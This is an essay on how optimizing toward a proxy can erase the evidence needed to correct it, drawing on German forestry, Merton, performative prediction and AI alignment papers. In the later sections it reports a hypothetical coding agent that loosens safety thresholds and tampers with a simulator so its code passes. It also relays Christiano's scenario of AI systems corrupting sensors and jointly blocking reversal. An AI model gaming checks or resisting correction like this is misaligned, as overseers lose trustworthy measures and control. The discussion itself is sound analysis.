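# Whether conforming the world to a measure destroys the evidence needed to correct it

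## How changing the world to fit a measure can hide the measure's faults

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal that is harder to measure. School authorities who want children to learn count test scores, and a forest owner who wants land that stays productive for generations counts cubic metres of timber. Every proxy leaves something out, which makes it easier to measure than the goal. The omission does limited harm as long as somebody can notice when the missing part starts to matter.

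On the optimistic view, known as continual correction, somebody usually notices when a measure is faulty. When results disappoint, people look for the cause and repair the measure, and they do so again if it fails again. This view has a respectable formal case behind it. The pessimistic view starts from the fact that people usually act on a measure as well as read it, and with enough power they change the world until it fits the measure. The measure then looks accurate, and the evidence that could have exposed its faults may be gone.

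### Goodhart's law

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats the popular wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's own version, from 1975, was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for the sake of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes that version in full.

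Manheim and Garrabrant model a regulator who cannot act on the goal G directly and so allows only states of the world in which a proxy M reaches some threshold. They describe four ways this can go wrong. In the simplest, M equals G plus random noise. Selecting for high M then also selects for positive noise, so G is predictably lower than M. This happens with any inexact measure. Second, high values of M may lie outside the range in which anyone has observed the relation between M and G. Third, the regulator's own action may change that relation, as when someone builds so many windmills in one area that they change the wind. Fourth, other people may game the measure in pursuit of their own goals.

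In all four cases, the proxy and the goal move together at first and then stop. This does harm, but anyone who measures both can see them diverge. The worry about destroyed evidence arises in the seemingly opposite case, where acting on the proxy improves its fit to the goal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that the world can shift in response to a predictor without any deliberate manipulation, so this can happen even if nobody cheats.

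### The argument, with four plots of forest

The worry comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A proxy omits something that matters to the goal.
2. People who act on the proxy remove the variation in whatever it omits.
3. Finding the omission requires that variation.
4. Therefore, once they have acted, nobody can detect the fault.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second needs a reason, since a forester who ignores undergrowth could leave it alone. The political scientist James C. Scott offers one in *Seeing Like a State*. He uses the word "legibility" for arranging land or people so that a central office can count and manage them. On Scott's account, a tax map covers only what interests the official, but once officials give its categories the force of law, land tenure comes to match the map. Large poultry firms similarly require the farmers they sign up to put up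 a standard building and follow the firm's rules on feed and timing. Because the farms are alike, one specialist can inspect a hundred of them. Features missing from the inspector's checklist tend to be removed because they make the checklist harder to use. German foresters did something similar when they planted spruce to fit their timber tables.

Epidemiology supports the third premise. Rose observed in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* that if everyone in a population has the same exposure to a necessary cause of disease, standard studies that compare individuals will not detect that cause, only what makes some people more susceptible than others. For example, if everyone in a country smoked twenty cigarettes a day, lung cancer would appear to be hereditary.

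In a hypothetical forest with four plots, each plot's long-run value is V = T + 2U, where T is its timber and U is its undergrowth. The owner manages the forest by timber alone, clears all the undergrowth and fills the space with trees.

| Plot | T before | U before | V before | T after | U after | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
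| C | 5 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 8 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mean | 5.75 | 2.5 | 10.75 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Before the conversion, timber is a bad guide to value. Their correlation is about −0.3, because the plots with the most timber have the least undergrowth. But an analyst could find the mistake from these four rows. Plots A and B have the same value, although B has two more units of timber and one fewer of undergrowth, so a unit of undergrowth must be worth two of timber. Plot C has one more unit of each than plot A and a value three higher, so a unit of timber must add one to the value and a unit of undergrowth two.

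After the conversion, average timber has risen by more than half and average value has fallen from 10.75 to 9, but T predicts V perfectly, so data from the new forest alone don't reveal a problem. Value is V = T + wU, where w is the unknown weight on undergrowth. This equation fits the four new plots exactly whether w is 0, 2 or 50, because U is zero in all of them. Statisticians would say that w is no longer identifiable, meaning that the available data could not determine it even in principle. A hundred more converted plots or a cleverer method would not help. Anyone who still had the old records of V, though, would immediately see that average value had fallen.

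The example simplifies reality in two ways. It lets the owner observe V, whereas long-run value takes a long time to appear. It also removes all the undergrowth, whereas real conversions leave some behind. When the data are noisy, the precision of any estimate of w depends on how much U still varies. If the spread of U halves, an analyst needs roughly four times as many plots to estimate w with the same precision. So the fault usually becomes harder to find gradually, and how much harder depends largely on how thoroughly people carry out the conversion.

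Uniformity also makes some things easier to learn. Scott notes that single-species stands made it much simpler to test fertilizer or weeding, because little else varied between stands. The owner of the converted plots can learn a lot about growing timber but nothing about undergrowth.

### Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy

The owner's belief that timber measures value was false of the old forest but is true of the new one. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the classic account of beliefs with this history, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that evokes new behaviour, which makes the false idea come true. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a flourishing bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, and by the end of the second day the bank is insolvent. Merton wrote that "the specious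 validity of the self-fulfilling prophecy perpetuates a reign of error," because the prophet can point to what happened as proof of having been right all along.

Merton's bank is fictional, so he could stipulate that it was sound before the run. Showing this for a real bank would require its books from that time. His main example, from American labour relations, relies instead on a comparison between industries. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers after the First World War took work from employers whose regular staff were on strike, and the unionists took this as confirmation of their belief. Merton countered that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had since admitted Black workers. He gives no figures, and those industries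 may have differed from the rest in other ways. But if every union had continued to exclude Black workers, he could not have made the comparison.

In a self-fulfilling prophecy, someone acts on a belief about a person or an institution, and the action makes the belief true. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds a condition that Merton left implicit, that at least some of those involved must mistake the belief for a simple response to the facts. Biggs considers this mistake understandable because beliefs often are responses to the facts. Some banks fail because they were insolvent, and some pupils do well because they have talent. To distinguish these cases from self-fulfilling prophecies, researchers need to know what would have happened if people had believed otherwise. They cannot learn this from the history of a single bank or pupil, so they have to find or create a comparison.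 They can tell teachers that some pupils, chosen at random, have unusual promise, and then compare those pupils with their classmates at the end of the year. Where experiments are impossible, they can look for older records, such as test results from before the teachers formed their expectations.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives an example from lending that is a modern version of the bank parable. A lender charges higher interest to people whom a model scores as likely to default, and the higher interest makes them even more likely to default. If the model had rated the same people as safer, the lender would have charged them less, and some of them might have repaid.

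Perdomo (2025) proves, in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, that there is practically no limit to how good a bad forecast can look. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p for some event, and the announcement itself moves the true probability to p + 0.01 if p is one half or less, and to p − 0.01 if p is more. If the forecaster switches at random between 0.5 and a number slightly above it, the event happens about half the time, as forecast. These forecasts pass a very broad class of statistical tests to within any chosen margin. Their average squared error, however, is about 0.25, which is as bad as any forecast can do in this setting. If the forecaster had announced 0, the event would have had a probability of 0.01, and the average squared error would also have been 0.01. The data from the even-odds forecasts don't show that a better forecast exists, so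 someone has to announce a different number and observe the result to find out.

Many predictions become less accurate when people act on them. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, contrasts traffic predictions, which can defeat themselves, with content recommendations, which can fulfil themselves. Merton called a self-defeating prediction a "suicidal prophecy" but did not pursue the idea. The error in such a prediction becomes visible, so the worry about hidden faults applies only where acting on a measure makes the world fit it better.

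### Variation, signals and people who can read them

The four plots lost their variation in undergrowth. A conversion can also remove independent signals, which show how the goal is faring without relying on the proxy. In a legend that Scott retells, Native Americans advised settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Scott suspects that the legend is simplified and that growers relied on many "partly redundant signals", including the leafing of the willows and the first hatch of mayflies. A prudent planter might wait if the other signals did not agree with the oak leaves. Redundancy allows one signal to contradict another, though it looks like waste to anyone who already has a good indicator. Even with U at zero on every plot, the forest owner might notice a problem from thinning soil or a lack of birds, if the conversion had left any such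 signals to observe.

Signals are also useless unless someone understands them. Scott uses mētis, from a Greek word for cunning, to mean the local, practical knowledge that people gain by doing. He retells a story from medical training about a physician who was remarkably good at spotting early syphilis but could not say how. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for weeks before the three of them worked out that he was responding to a slight tremor of the eyes. The tremor had been in plain view, but until then perhaps only he could use it. Scott also argues that in unpredictable tasks, such as erosion control, only someone with wide experience can interpret the result of each step well enough to choose the next one.

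This loss may be the hardest of the three to reverse. An owner can replant undergrowth, at some expense, or start counting birds again. But practical knowledge depends on a community that keeps practising and sharing what it learns, and old field notes can outlast everyone who knew how to read them. Scott does not regret every such loss. Hardly anyone misses the washboard, and older Bugis seamen in Indonesia remark that anyone can steer with charts and compasses. In these cases the new tools serve the purpose of the old skill. The danger is losing know-how about something the new measure leaves out.

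### Holdouts and independent measures

People can protect themselves by leaving some cases alone. A holdout is a group that they deliberately exclude from an optimization or intervention so that it can serve as a comparison. Suppose the forest owner had spared plot C, which has 5 units of timber and a value of 13. The rule that holds in the converted plots would predict a value of 5. If undergrowth is the only relevant difference between plot C and the others, its four units of undergrowth account for the missing 8, which gives undergrowth a weight of 2. The owner could not recover this weight from any number of converted plots. But a single plot may well differ in other ways, so it is better to keep several and choose them at random.

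The other protection is an independent measure, meaning a measure of the goal that nobody is rewarded for raising. The old records of V are an example. They show that average value fell by 1.75, which is enough to cause alarm, but they do not identify the undergrowth as the cause, and an owner who liked the new forest could blame the weather. The relation between a proxy and its goal may also change over the years, which is called drift, and comparing old records with new ones cannot separate the effects of drift from those of conversion. Comparing plot C with its neighbours rules out the weather as an explanation, because they have all had the same weather.

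Holdouts have their own drawbacks, since the owner forgoes timber on plot C, and if a conversion is good, the spared cases miss its benefits. Holdouts also depend on independent measures more than they may seem to. By timber alone, plot C is the worst plot in the forest, with 5 units against an average of 9 or more elsewhere, so a manager who looked only at timber would want to convert it next. An independent measure needs no untouched cases and may be cheap to maintain, but it stops being independent once someone's pay depends on it.

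A holdout has a clear advantage over records for finding faults that nobody anticipated. Records contain only what their makers thought worth writing down. If the old foresters noted timber and value but never undergrowth, no later reader can learn about the undergrowth from their records. Plot C still has its undergrowth, along with everything else nobody thought to count, and someone who knows forests can go and look.

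## When repeated correction works and what the corrector must be able to see

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic defence of continual correction in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued against "utopian engineering", the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint, and recommended "piecemeal social engineering", the reform of one institution at a time. A piecemeal reformer might set up unemployment insurance or a new kind of arbitration court to relieve existing suffering. If the reform goes wrong, it does limited damage and somebody can adjust it.

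Popper's case for small reforms rests as much on what reformers can learn as on caution. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he argued that planners who change everything at once learn little, because they cannot tell which change produced which result. He also anticipated a version of the worry about destroyed evidence. He argued that central planners cannot gather everything that millions of people know and want, so they try to make people more alike, with propaganda if necessary. This stifles criticism that could have revealed their mistakes, so the planners lose knowledge as they gain power. Popper was therefore optimistic about correction only where reforms stay small and people remain free to complain.

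In a similar spirit, Scott ends *Seeing Like a State* with four rules for planners. They should take small steps and stop to observe before choosing the next one. They should prefer interventions they can undo. On this point Scott quotes the ecologist Aldo Leopold, whose first rule of tinkering was to keep all the parts. They should plan for surprises, for instance by preparing farmland so it can grow any of several crops. They should also assume that the people who later live or work with a plan will find ways to improve it, and leave them room to do so.

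Under these rules, the owner of the four forest plots would have cleared the undergrowth from one plot and waited, leaving the other three for comparison. But it is hard to know how long to wait. Whether a step is small enough depends on how quickly its effects appear, and an owner who clears one plot a year may clear all four before the first shows any harm.

### What happens to the attributes a proxy omits

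Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which repeated correction provably succeeds. They describe the world by L attributes, all of which a person values. The value of a state, U, rises with every attribute, and so does a constraint function, C, which represents the use of limited resources. Only states with C at or below zero are feasible. Each attribute has a minimum value.

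The person cannot change the world directly and has to work through an optimizer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have an AI system in mind, though the mathematics would apply equally well to a government department. The person gives the optimizer a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The optimizer then changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

They prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the optimizer could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, raising the proxy further.

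Such an outcome need not be bad, because the floors may be harmless. A further theorem describes when it is bad. Its main condition is that, for any level of value, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. Under the theorem's conditions, for any level of value, however low, the optimizer will eventually bring the world to that level or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every proxy that omits at least one attribute, and for every method of optimizing it.

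Their worked example is a system that recommends content to users. It has four attributes: advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Value is A + B + C + D, and the squares of the four may sum to at most 100. Each extra unit of an attribute therefore uses more of the 100 than the last. Raising an attribute from 0 to 1 uses 1, while raising it from 5 to 6 uses 11. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so they use A + B as the proxy.

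Suppose the system starts at (5, 5, 5, 5), which is worth 20, the most the budget allows. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimizing A + B shifts the whole budget to A and B and ends near (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), which is worth 14.1. The proxy, meanwhile, rises from 10, which is half of the system's value, to 14.1, which is all of it. As in the converted forest, the proxy has become accurate while the system has lost value, because the attributes the proxy leaves out are now zero.

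From that starting point, value falls immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a system that starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, where the proxy helps for a while. The table follows one such path from (1, 1, 7, 7), along which A stays equal to B and C stays equal to D. An attribute's sensitivity is the value that one more unit of budget would add if spent on it, which in this example is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s.

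| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy A + B | Value | Sensitivity of A and B | Sensitivity of C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3) | 12.8 | 18.8 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0.07 | no upper limit |

The proxy rises with each row of the table. By the fifth row it has risen sevenfold, but the system is worth the same as at the start.

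### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person intervene at regular intervals. At each check, the person looks at the state of the world and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the optimizer off. Without further assumptions, this achieves nothing, because the optimizer could destroy a vast amount of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the next check. The only safe choice is therefore to switch it off immediately.

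They therefore assume that the optimizer is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so allows it to raise the proxy. Under this assumption, they prove that if the person builds the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, any sufficiently small move that raises the proxy also raises value. The person can make many such moves in a row by checking often and rebuilding the proxy each time the ranking changes.

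In the table, A and B are the most sensitive attributes at the start, so A + B is the right proxy. It remains right until (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer holds. Someone who checks at that point can stop with a value of 20. By (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3), C and D have become the most sensitive, so someone who checks this late can make them the proxy until the system recovers.

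The guarantee depends on all of the following:

- The person sees the whole state of the world at each check, including the attributes that the proxy omits.
- The person knows which attributes are the most sensitive at that moment, which requires knowing how value depends on each of them.
- The world changes so slowly between checks that the ranking still holds at the next one.
- The optimizer wastes nothing.
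- The person can still change the optimizer's instructions or switch it off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also keep the compactness assumption and require smooth functions with no increasing returns (U is concave and C is convex). Even then, progress can stall before the best state. At (3, 3, 3, 8.5), which is worth about 17.5, three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity. An optimizer told to raise two of them might take resources from the third, which is just as valuable, instead of from the fourth, which is plentiful. To prevent this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build the proxy from the most and least sensitive attributes and require the optimizer to hold all the others constant. Repeated updating then reaches the best possible state.

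In this example, a small repair achieves more the further an attribute has run down, which favours continual correction. The attribute's sensitivity rises from 0.1 at a level of 5 to 0.5 at a level of 1 and 5 at a level of 0.1. If someone at the end state restores a single unit of diversity, advertising revenue falls by only 0.07 units and value rises from 14.1 to 15.1. A modest trial would therefore expose the fault, even after the optimizer has removed all the diversity.

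But someone has to measure diversity, or value itself, to see that result. A manager who looked only at A + B would record a loss of 0.07 and cancel the trial. The trial also works only because the model lets people restore a depleted attribute on the same terms as before. In effect, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that Scott's rule about reversibility is met, but some losses, such as the extinction of a species, can't be reversed.

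### Neth's objections

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), criticizes both halves of this work, the theorem about harm and the proposed cure.

Neth finds the compactness condition both too weak and too strong as a condition for harm. It is too weak because the theorem predicts harm only if the features' minimum values are low enough. In Neth's example, two features, x and y, have a combined value of x + y, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. Someone who starts at (2, 2), worth 4, and maximizes x alone ends near (4.25, 0), worth about 4.25. The compactness condition holds, but the person ends up slightly better off because y cannot fall below zero. Starting from (3, 3), the same policy would have reduced value from 6 to about 4.25.

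The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every value function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth applies an S-shaped function to x + y, which keeps all the values between 0 and 1 without changing how the states rank. Maximizing x from (3, 3) does the same kind of harm as before, but the condition now fails, so the theorem no longer applies.

Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. If so, anyone who optimizes the proxy for long enough will end up worse off than they started. The recommender at (5, 5, 5, 5) meets this condition, since no feasible state without diversity is worth more than 17.3. Fixed proxies therefore remain dangerous despite Neth's criticism of the original theorem, but the argument now rests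 on a more modest claim, that the present arrangement gives some weight to things the proxy ignores.

A more serious objection to the cure is that, to update a proxy as prescribed, people must be able to measure every attribute and know how much each one currently adds to value, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth also doubts that an optimizer could hold constant attributes that nobody can measure. Neth directs both objections at the result about reaching the best state, the only one that requires holding attributes constant. But the more modest guarantee of improvement also requires someone to rank the attributes by sensitivity, so it has the same measurement problem.

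Neth suggests "chill optimization", in which people optimize the best proxy they have for as long as things seem to be getting better. When things get worse, they stop, look for a better proxy and start again. They need to know only whether value is rising or falling. But they have no assurance of reaching the best state, or even of improving on the present one, since value might fall from the first step.

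Even the direction of change can be hard to establish. Neth points out that harm may be delayed or fall on something nobody measures, and that a decline may have an unrelated cause, such as a natural disaster. Independent measures and holdouts can help, though not if the harm appears too late to undo.

### Christiano's forecast that correction will stop working

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives reasons to think that writing a safe objective at the outset is even harder than updating a proxy. The paper considers an extremely capable AI agent that pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under the paper's assumptions, designers would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information to make the objective safe. These assumptions are strong. In the basic version, for instance, learning how good one outcome is does not help anyone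 judge another.

Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they identify it, but find it hard to list all the failures beforehand. This supports correcting objectives along the way, and they expect that continual updating would help, though they leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe. One of their hypothetical examples shows how updating might fail. An electricity company scores a coding agent on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that its code passes. Both scores look good while the risk of a large blackout grows. The company could patch the objective if it knew about the problem, but the agent has tampered with the instruments that would have revealed it.

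*What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), describes how something similar might happen to a whole society. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether electing Alice would bring about the society he wants, because the results come late and are hard to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, so that people become better at raising reported life satisfaction without becoming equally good at improving lives.

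Christiano accepts that correction will work "for a while". People will notice failures, improve the proxies and ban particular abuses. But as the economy becomes more complex, finding the faults becomes too difficult for unaided human reasoning. People then use trial and error for this too, and judge the results by some other easily measured target. The evidence also gets worse, because a police force under pressure to reduce complaints and make citizens feel secure can do both by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

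By the time they do agree, they may be unable to act. Christiano expects the many systems pursuing simple targets to end up opposing large-scale repairs. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he imagined a society that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". The society would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could collectively prevent anyone from reversing the change.

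This forecast rests on general reasoning, without data or a formal model. Christiano was also describing what he thought failure would look like if it happened. In the comments on his post, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke (2020) tried to fill in the argument with five mechanisms that could make such a situation permanent. Competition forces organizations to keep using harmful systems, and those who profit from the systems lobby against regulation. People cannot clearly tell whether anything is wrong, and they lose the skills they would need to manage without the systems. The systems themselves also resist change. Only some of these mechanisms involve missing evidence. In Clarke's example of climate change, scientists documented the problem, but emissions continued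 largely because individual companies gained by burning fossil fuels, which better measurement would have done little to change.

Uncertainty about whether anything is wrong and the loss of skills are closer to the worry about destroyed evidence. Clarke argues that GDP, health statistics and reported security would all look excellent because they would be the quantities being optimized. Critics would have only a vague sense that life could be better. If AI systems did the work of doctors and lawyers, societies would probably close most medical and law schools to save money, and few people could then judge the work or take it over.

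Clarke also repeats a claim by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that has the same structure as the converted forest. An algorithm designed to get clicks can get more of them by making users more predictable, and Russell argues that people with extreme political views click more predictably. If so, the algorithm would change its users until its predictions about them came true. This is an argument about incentives, and Clarke offers no measurements of how much this has happened.

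### The objection from historical precedent

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply to Christiano from the end of the 2010s, cites the record of earlier technologies. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which efficiently solves a large class of optimization problems. He used it to plan his diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

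The post concludes from this that, in general, people try a new method on every problem they can find, soon discover where it fails, and stop using it there, usually without much harm. Computers did not make people forget about love or justice, although no computer could calculate either. The post also points out that by 2019 people were already using machine learning widely, with no clear sign of the slow catastrophe that Christiano described.

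Dantzig's story supports the claim that people notice failures, but he was unusually well placed to notice them. He read the menu before eating anything, and he already knew what a meal looks like. If the menu had listed ordinary dishes but lacked a vitamin that was also missing from his tables, he would have had no reason to object. His repeated corrections never produced a good diet, but he could fall back on an older way of choosing food.

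In a related reply, a commenter on the post argued that Dantzig could explore his algorithm's faults without risk because it only gave advice, whereas Christiano has in mind systems that act in the world before anyone has checked each decision. Another commenter thought the scenario applied only once AI was responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90 percent, and that this had no historical precedent. That answers the objection, but if earlier technologies are too different to count against Christiano's forecast, they are also too different to support it.

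One of Clarke's historical examples concerns police statistics. Under CompStat, a system that New York's police used to track crime and judge performance, reported crime in one year was down by 80 percent, while officers in interviews put the fall at about 40 percent. These figures come from a podcast, so they deserve some caution. The evidence for correcting the statistics came from people who knew how they were made and were willing to talk. Clarke worries that AI systems would be harder to question. In a comment, the AI researcher Rohin Shah answered that machine-learning systems are far easier to inspect than human minds, so replacing individual officials with them need not make an institution more opaque. Clarke, who had been thinking of replacing whole institutions, agreed that this was a good point.

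In the comments on Christiano's post, Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make this problem worse, observing that human organizations already chase easily measured targets and usually keep the damage within limits. Christiano replied that machine learning consists largely of trying many things and doing more of what works, which favours measurable goals. He agreed, though, that advanced AI need not always have this bias.

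Shah thought people would probably solve the problem by default, because better AI could also strengthen human reasoning. The researcher Carl Shulman similarly expected people with reasonably trustworthy AI to use it at once to build better systems and undo earlier damage. On this view, the corrector's ability to see problems improves along with the optimizer. Christiano partly agreed. He thought most plausible ways of corrupting a sensor would pass through stages at which a weaker AI could recognize the signs, so people could prevent the most blatant deception for a long time. But he also expected that when things had gone badly wrong, video of the results would still look fine to the people rating it, who would need to understand facts beyond human comprehension to see the problem.

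## German spruce forests planted to fit the timber tables

The forest with four plots is hypothetical but based on real history. Between about 1765 and 1800, officials and foresters in Prussia and Saxony worked out how to measure a forest by its timber. During the nineteenth century, their successors reorganized most large German forests to suit the measurements. Scott opens *Seeing Like a State* with this history, which he calls a parable. Readers can check much of it because foresters have kept measuring some plots of trees for about 150 years.

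### From counting trees to planting them

Before the reforms, the crown's foresters divided a forest into as many equal plots as the trees took years to mature, and felled one plot a year. According to Scott, this made revenue hard to plan, because maps were poor and the most valuable trees were unevenly spread. By the late eighteenth century officials also feared a shortage of wood, and several states held competitions to design more efficient stoves.

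Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at a more precise count. His assistants walked side by side through a sample plot, carrying boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and tagged every tree with the matching nail. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so Beckmann could subtract those left over to find how many trees of each size the plot contained. The plot was typical of the forest, so foresters could scale up the result to estimate all the timber and, with assumed prices, the revenue.

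Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree (*Normalbaum*) of each size contained. They started from the volume of a cone and checked their results against real trees. Foresters used these figures to compile yield tables, which list the timber to expect from trees of a given age and size under normal conditions. Later tables also sort land into classes by how well trees grow on it. A forester finds the age and height of a stand, looks up the matching class, and reads off how much wood the stand should produce in future years.

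After describing existing forests, foresters began planting ones that were easier to describe. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts at the same time in straight rows, because a table of standard trees works best where all the trees are alike. Crews with little training could look after such a forest by following written rules, and the chief forester could in principle manage it from an office. In practice, the forests never fully matched the tables, because storms and insects interfered and villagers kept grazing animals and gathering firewood.

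About three-quarters of the trees in the old forests were broadleaved species such as oak and beech. Foresters first planted Norway spruce to restore mixed forests that people had overused, but the first crop made so much money that few foresters went back to mixtures. Peasants lost grazing, food and medicines. They would have noticed these losses at once, though a table of timber volumes did not record them.

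### The second crop

By the foresters' own measure, the new forest did well for most of a century, since a crop of spruce could take 80 years to mature. It reversed the decline in the wood supply and raised the income from the land. For the later damage, Scott relies on the forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote that it took about a century to show clearly. Many pure stands grew excellently in the first generation but fell back in the second. Over two or three generations of pure spruce, he wrote, the land commonly dropped by one or two classes, a loss of 20 to 30 percent of production.

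Scott argues that the first crop lived off soil built up by the old mixed forest. When foresters cleared undergrowth and dead wood, they removed the habitat of many of the insects, birds and mammals that help form soil. Less litter fell on the ground, and the soil became thinner and poorer. Growth declined steeply once the spruce had used up what the old forest had left behind. If he is right, the timber figures for the first crop were misleading because they counted the depletion of the soil as growth.

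A yield table can still seem accurate after such a decline. If spruce grows slowly on a piece of land, the forester puts the land in a lower class, and the figures for that class fit. Foresters can recognize the deterioration only if they know that the land once belonged to a higher class. *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, notes that foresters rarely keep records from one rotation to the next (a rotation is one crop, from planting to felling). They also change their measuring conventions and often don't record exactly where their sample plots were.

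In Saxony, the forester Eilhard Wiedemann was able to make the comparison. His 190-page study, *Zuwachsrückgang und Wuchsstockungen der Fichte in den mittleren und unteren Höhenlagen* (1925), examined the declining growth of spruce in the Saxon state forests. The Saxon finance ministry, which had the strongest interest in timber revenue, commissioned the study.

In a study published in 1923, Wiedemann compared spruce stands near Tharandt that began between 1700 and 1730 with the stands that followed them between 1825 and 1845 (described in Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues, 2018, *Maintenance of long-term experiments for unique insights into forest growth dynamics*). Judged by height, the later stands were two yield classes lower, which matches the worse end of Plochmann's range. Height is a good guide here because thinning barely affects it.

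The comparison has weaknesses as a test of Scott's account. The older stands began decades before the first yield tables, so they were not the first crop of the new forestry. More than a century separates the two groups, and Wiedemann blamed the climate as well as how foresters had managed the land. According to the FAO review, later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem. The review also warns that most early comparisons began because someone was already worried about yields, so the older literature may overstate how common decline was. Many plantations have no recorded problems, which the review takes as a sign that their managers saw no obvious ones. That is reasonable for a collapse in growth, but a manager without old records could easily miss a loss of 10 percent.

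### What the experimental plots show

From 1870 onwards, German foresters set up research stations to follow the same plots of trees over many decades, knowing that they would not live to use the results. Pretzsch and colleagues explain that such long studies were needed because a forester in a temperate climate takes about 100 years to learn how productive a single crop of trees is, whereas an agronomist can test a new kind of potato in about 100 days.

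Many of these experiments include an unthinned plot as a reference for the thinned plots nearby. Foresters remove only its dead and dying trees and some bent ones. They also record all the wood they take out of every plot, so they know each plot's total production as well as what is still standing. An ordinary forest inventory usually lacks this history.

Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014), in *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, used 36 spruce plots and 22 beech plots, each of a single species and age and at most moderately thinned. They estimated that volume growth in a 75-year-old stand in 2000 was 10 percent higher for spruce and 30 percent higher for beech than in a stand of the same age in 1960. Foresters had planted these species to follow standard yield tables, but after 1960 growth rates and standing timber exceeded the tables' range by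 50 to 100 percent.

*Forest growth in Europe shows diverging large regional trends* (Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues, 2023) is a larger study covering a longer period. It analysed 642 plots across Europe, again of single species, and estimated that between 1915 and 2015 the annual growth of woody biomass in stands of a given age rose by 18 percent for spruce, 35 percent for Scots pine, 46 percent for oak and 75 percent for beech. The plots are not a representative sample of European forests and leave large gaps in the east and south.

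Foresters have also compared successive crops on the same land. In a 1991 study of German spruce on poor to medium sites, which Pretzsch and colleagues summarize in their 2018 review, the new stands were on course to be up to seven metres taller at age 100 than their predecessors. In southwestern Sweden, researchers measured permanent plots through two generations of spruce in a uniform area of about 100 hectares. The first grew mainly between 1880 and 1919 and the second between 1950 and 1989. By age 40, the second generation had produced 40 percent more wood than the first, and its tallest trees were about 20 percent taller.

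Measuring growth in cubic metres overstates the gain, because the wood on some of the German plots has become 8 to 12 percent less dense since 1900. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that pure spruce generally fails in the second generation. If Plochmann's loss of 20 to 30 percent had been typical and nothing else had changed, growth on these plots should have fallen.

### Why faster growth does not settle the matter

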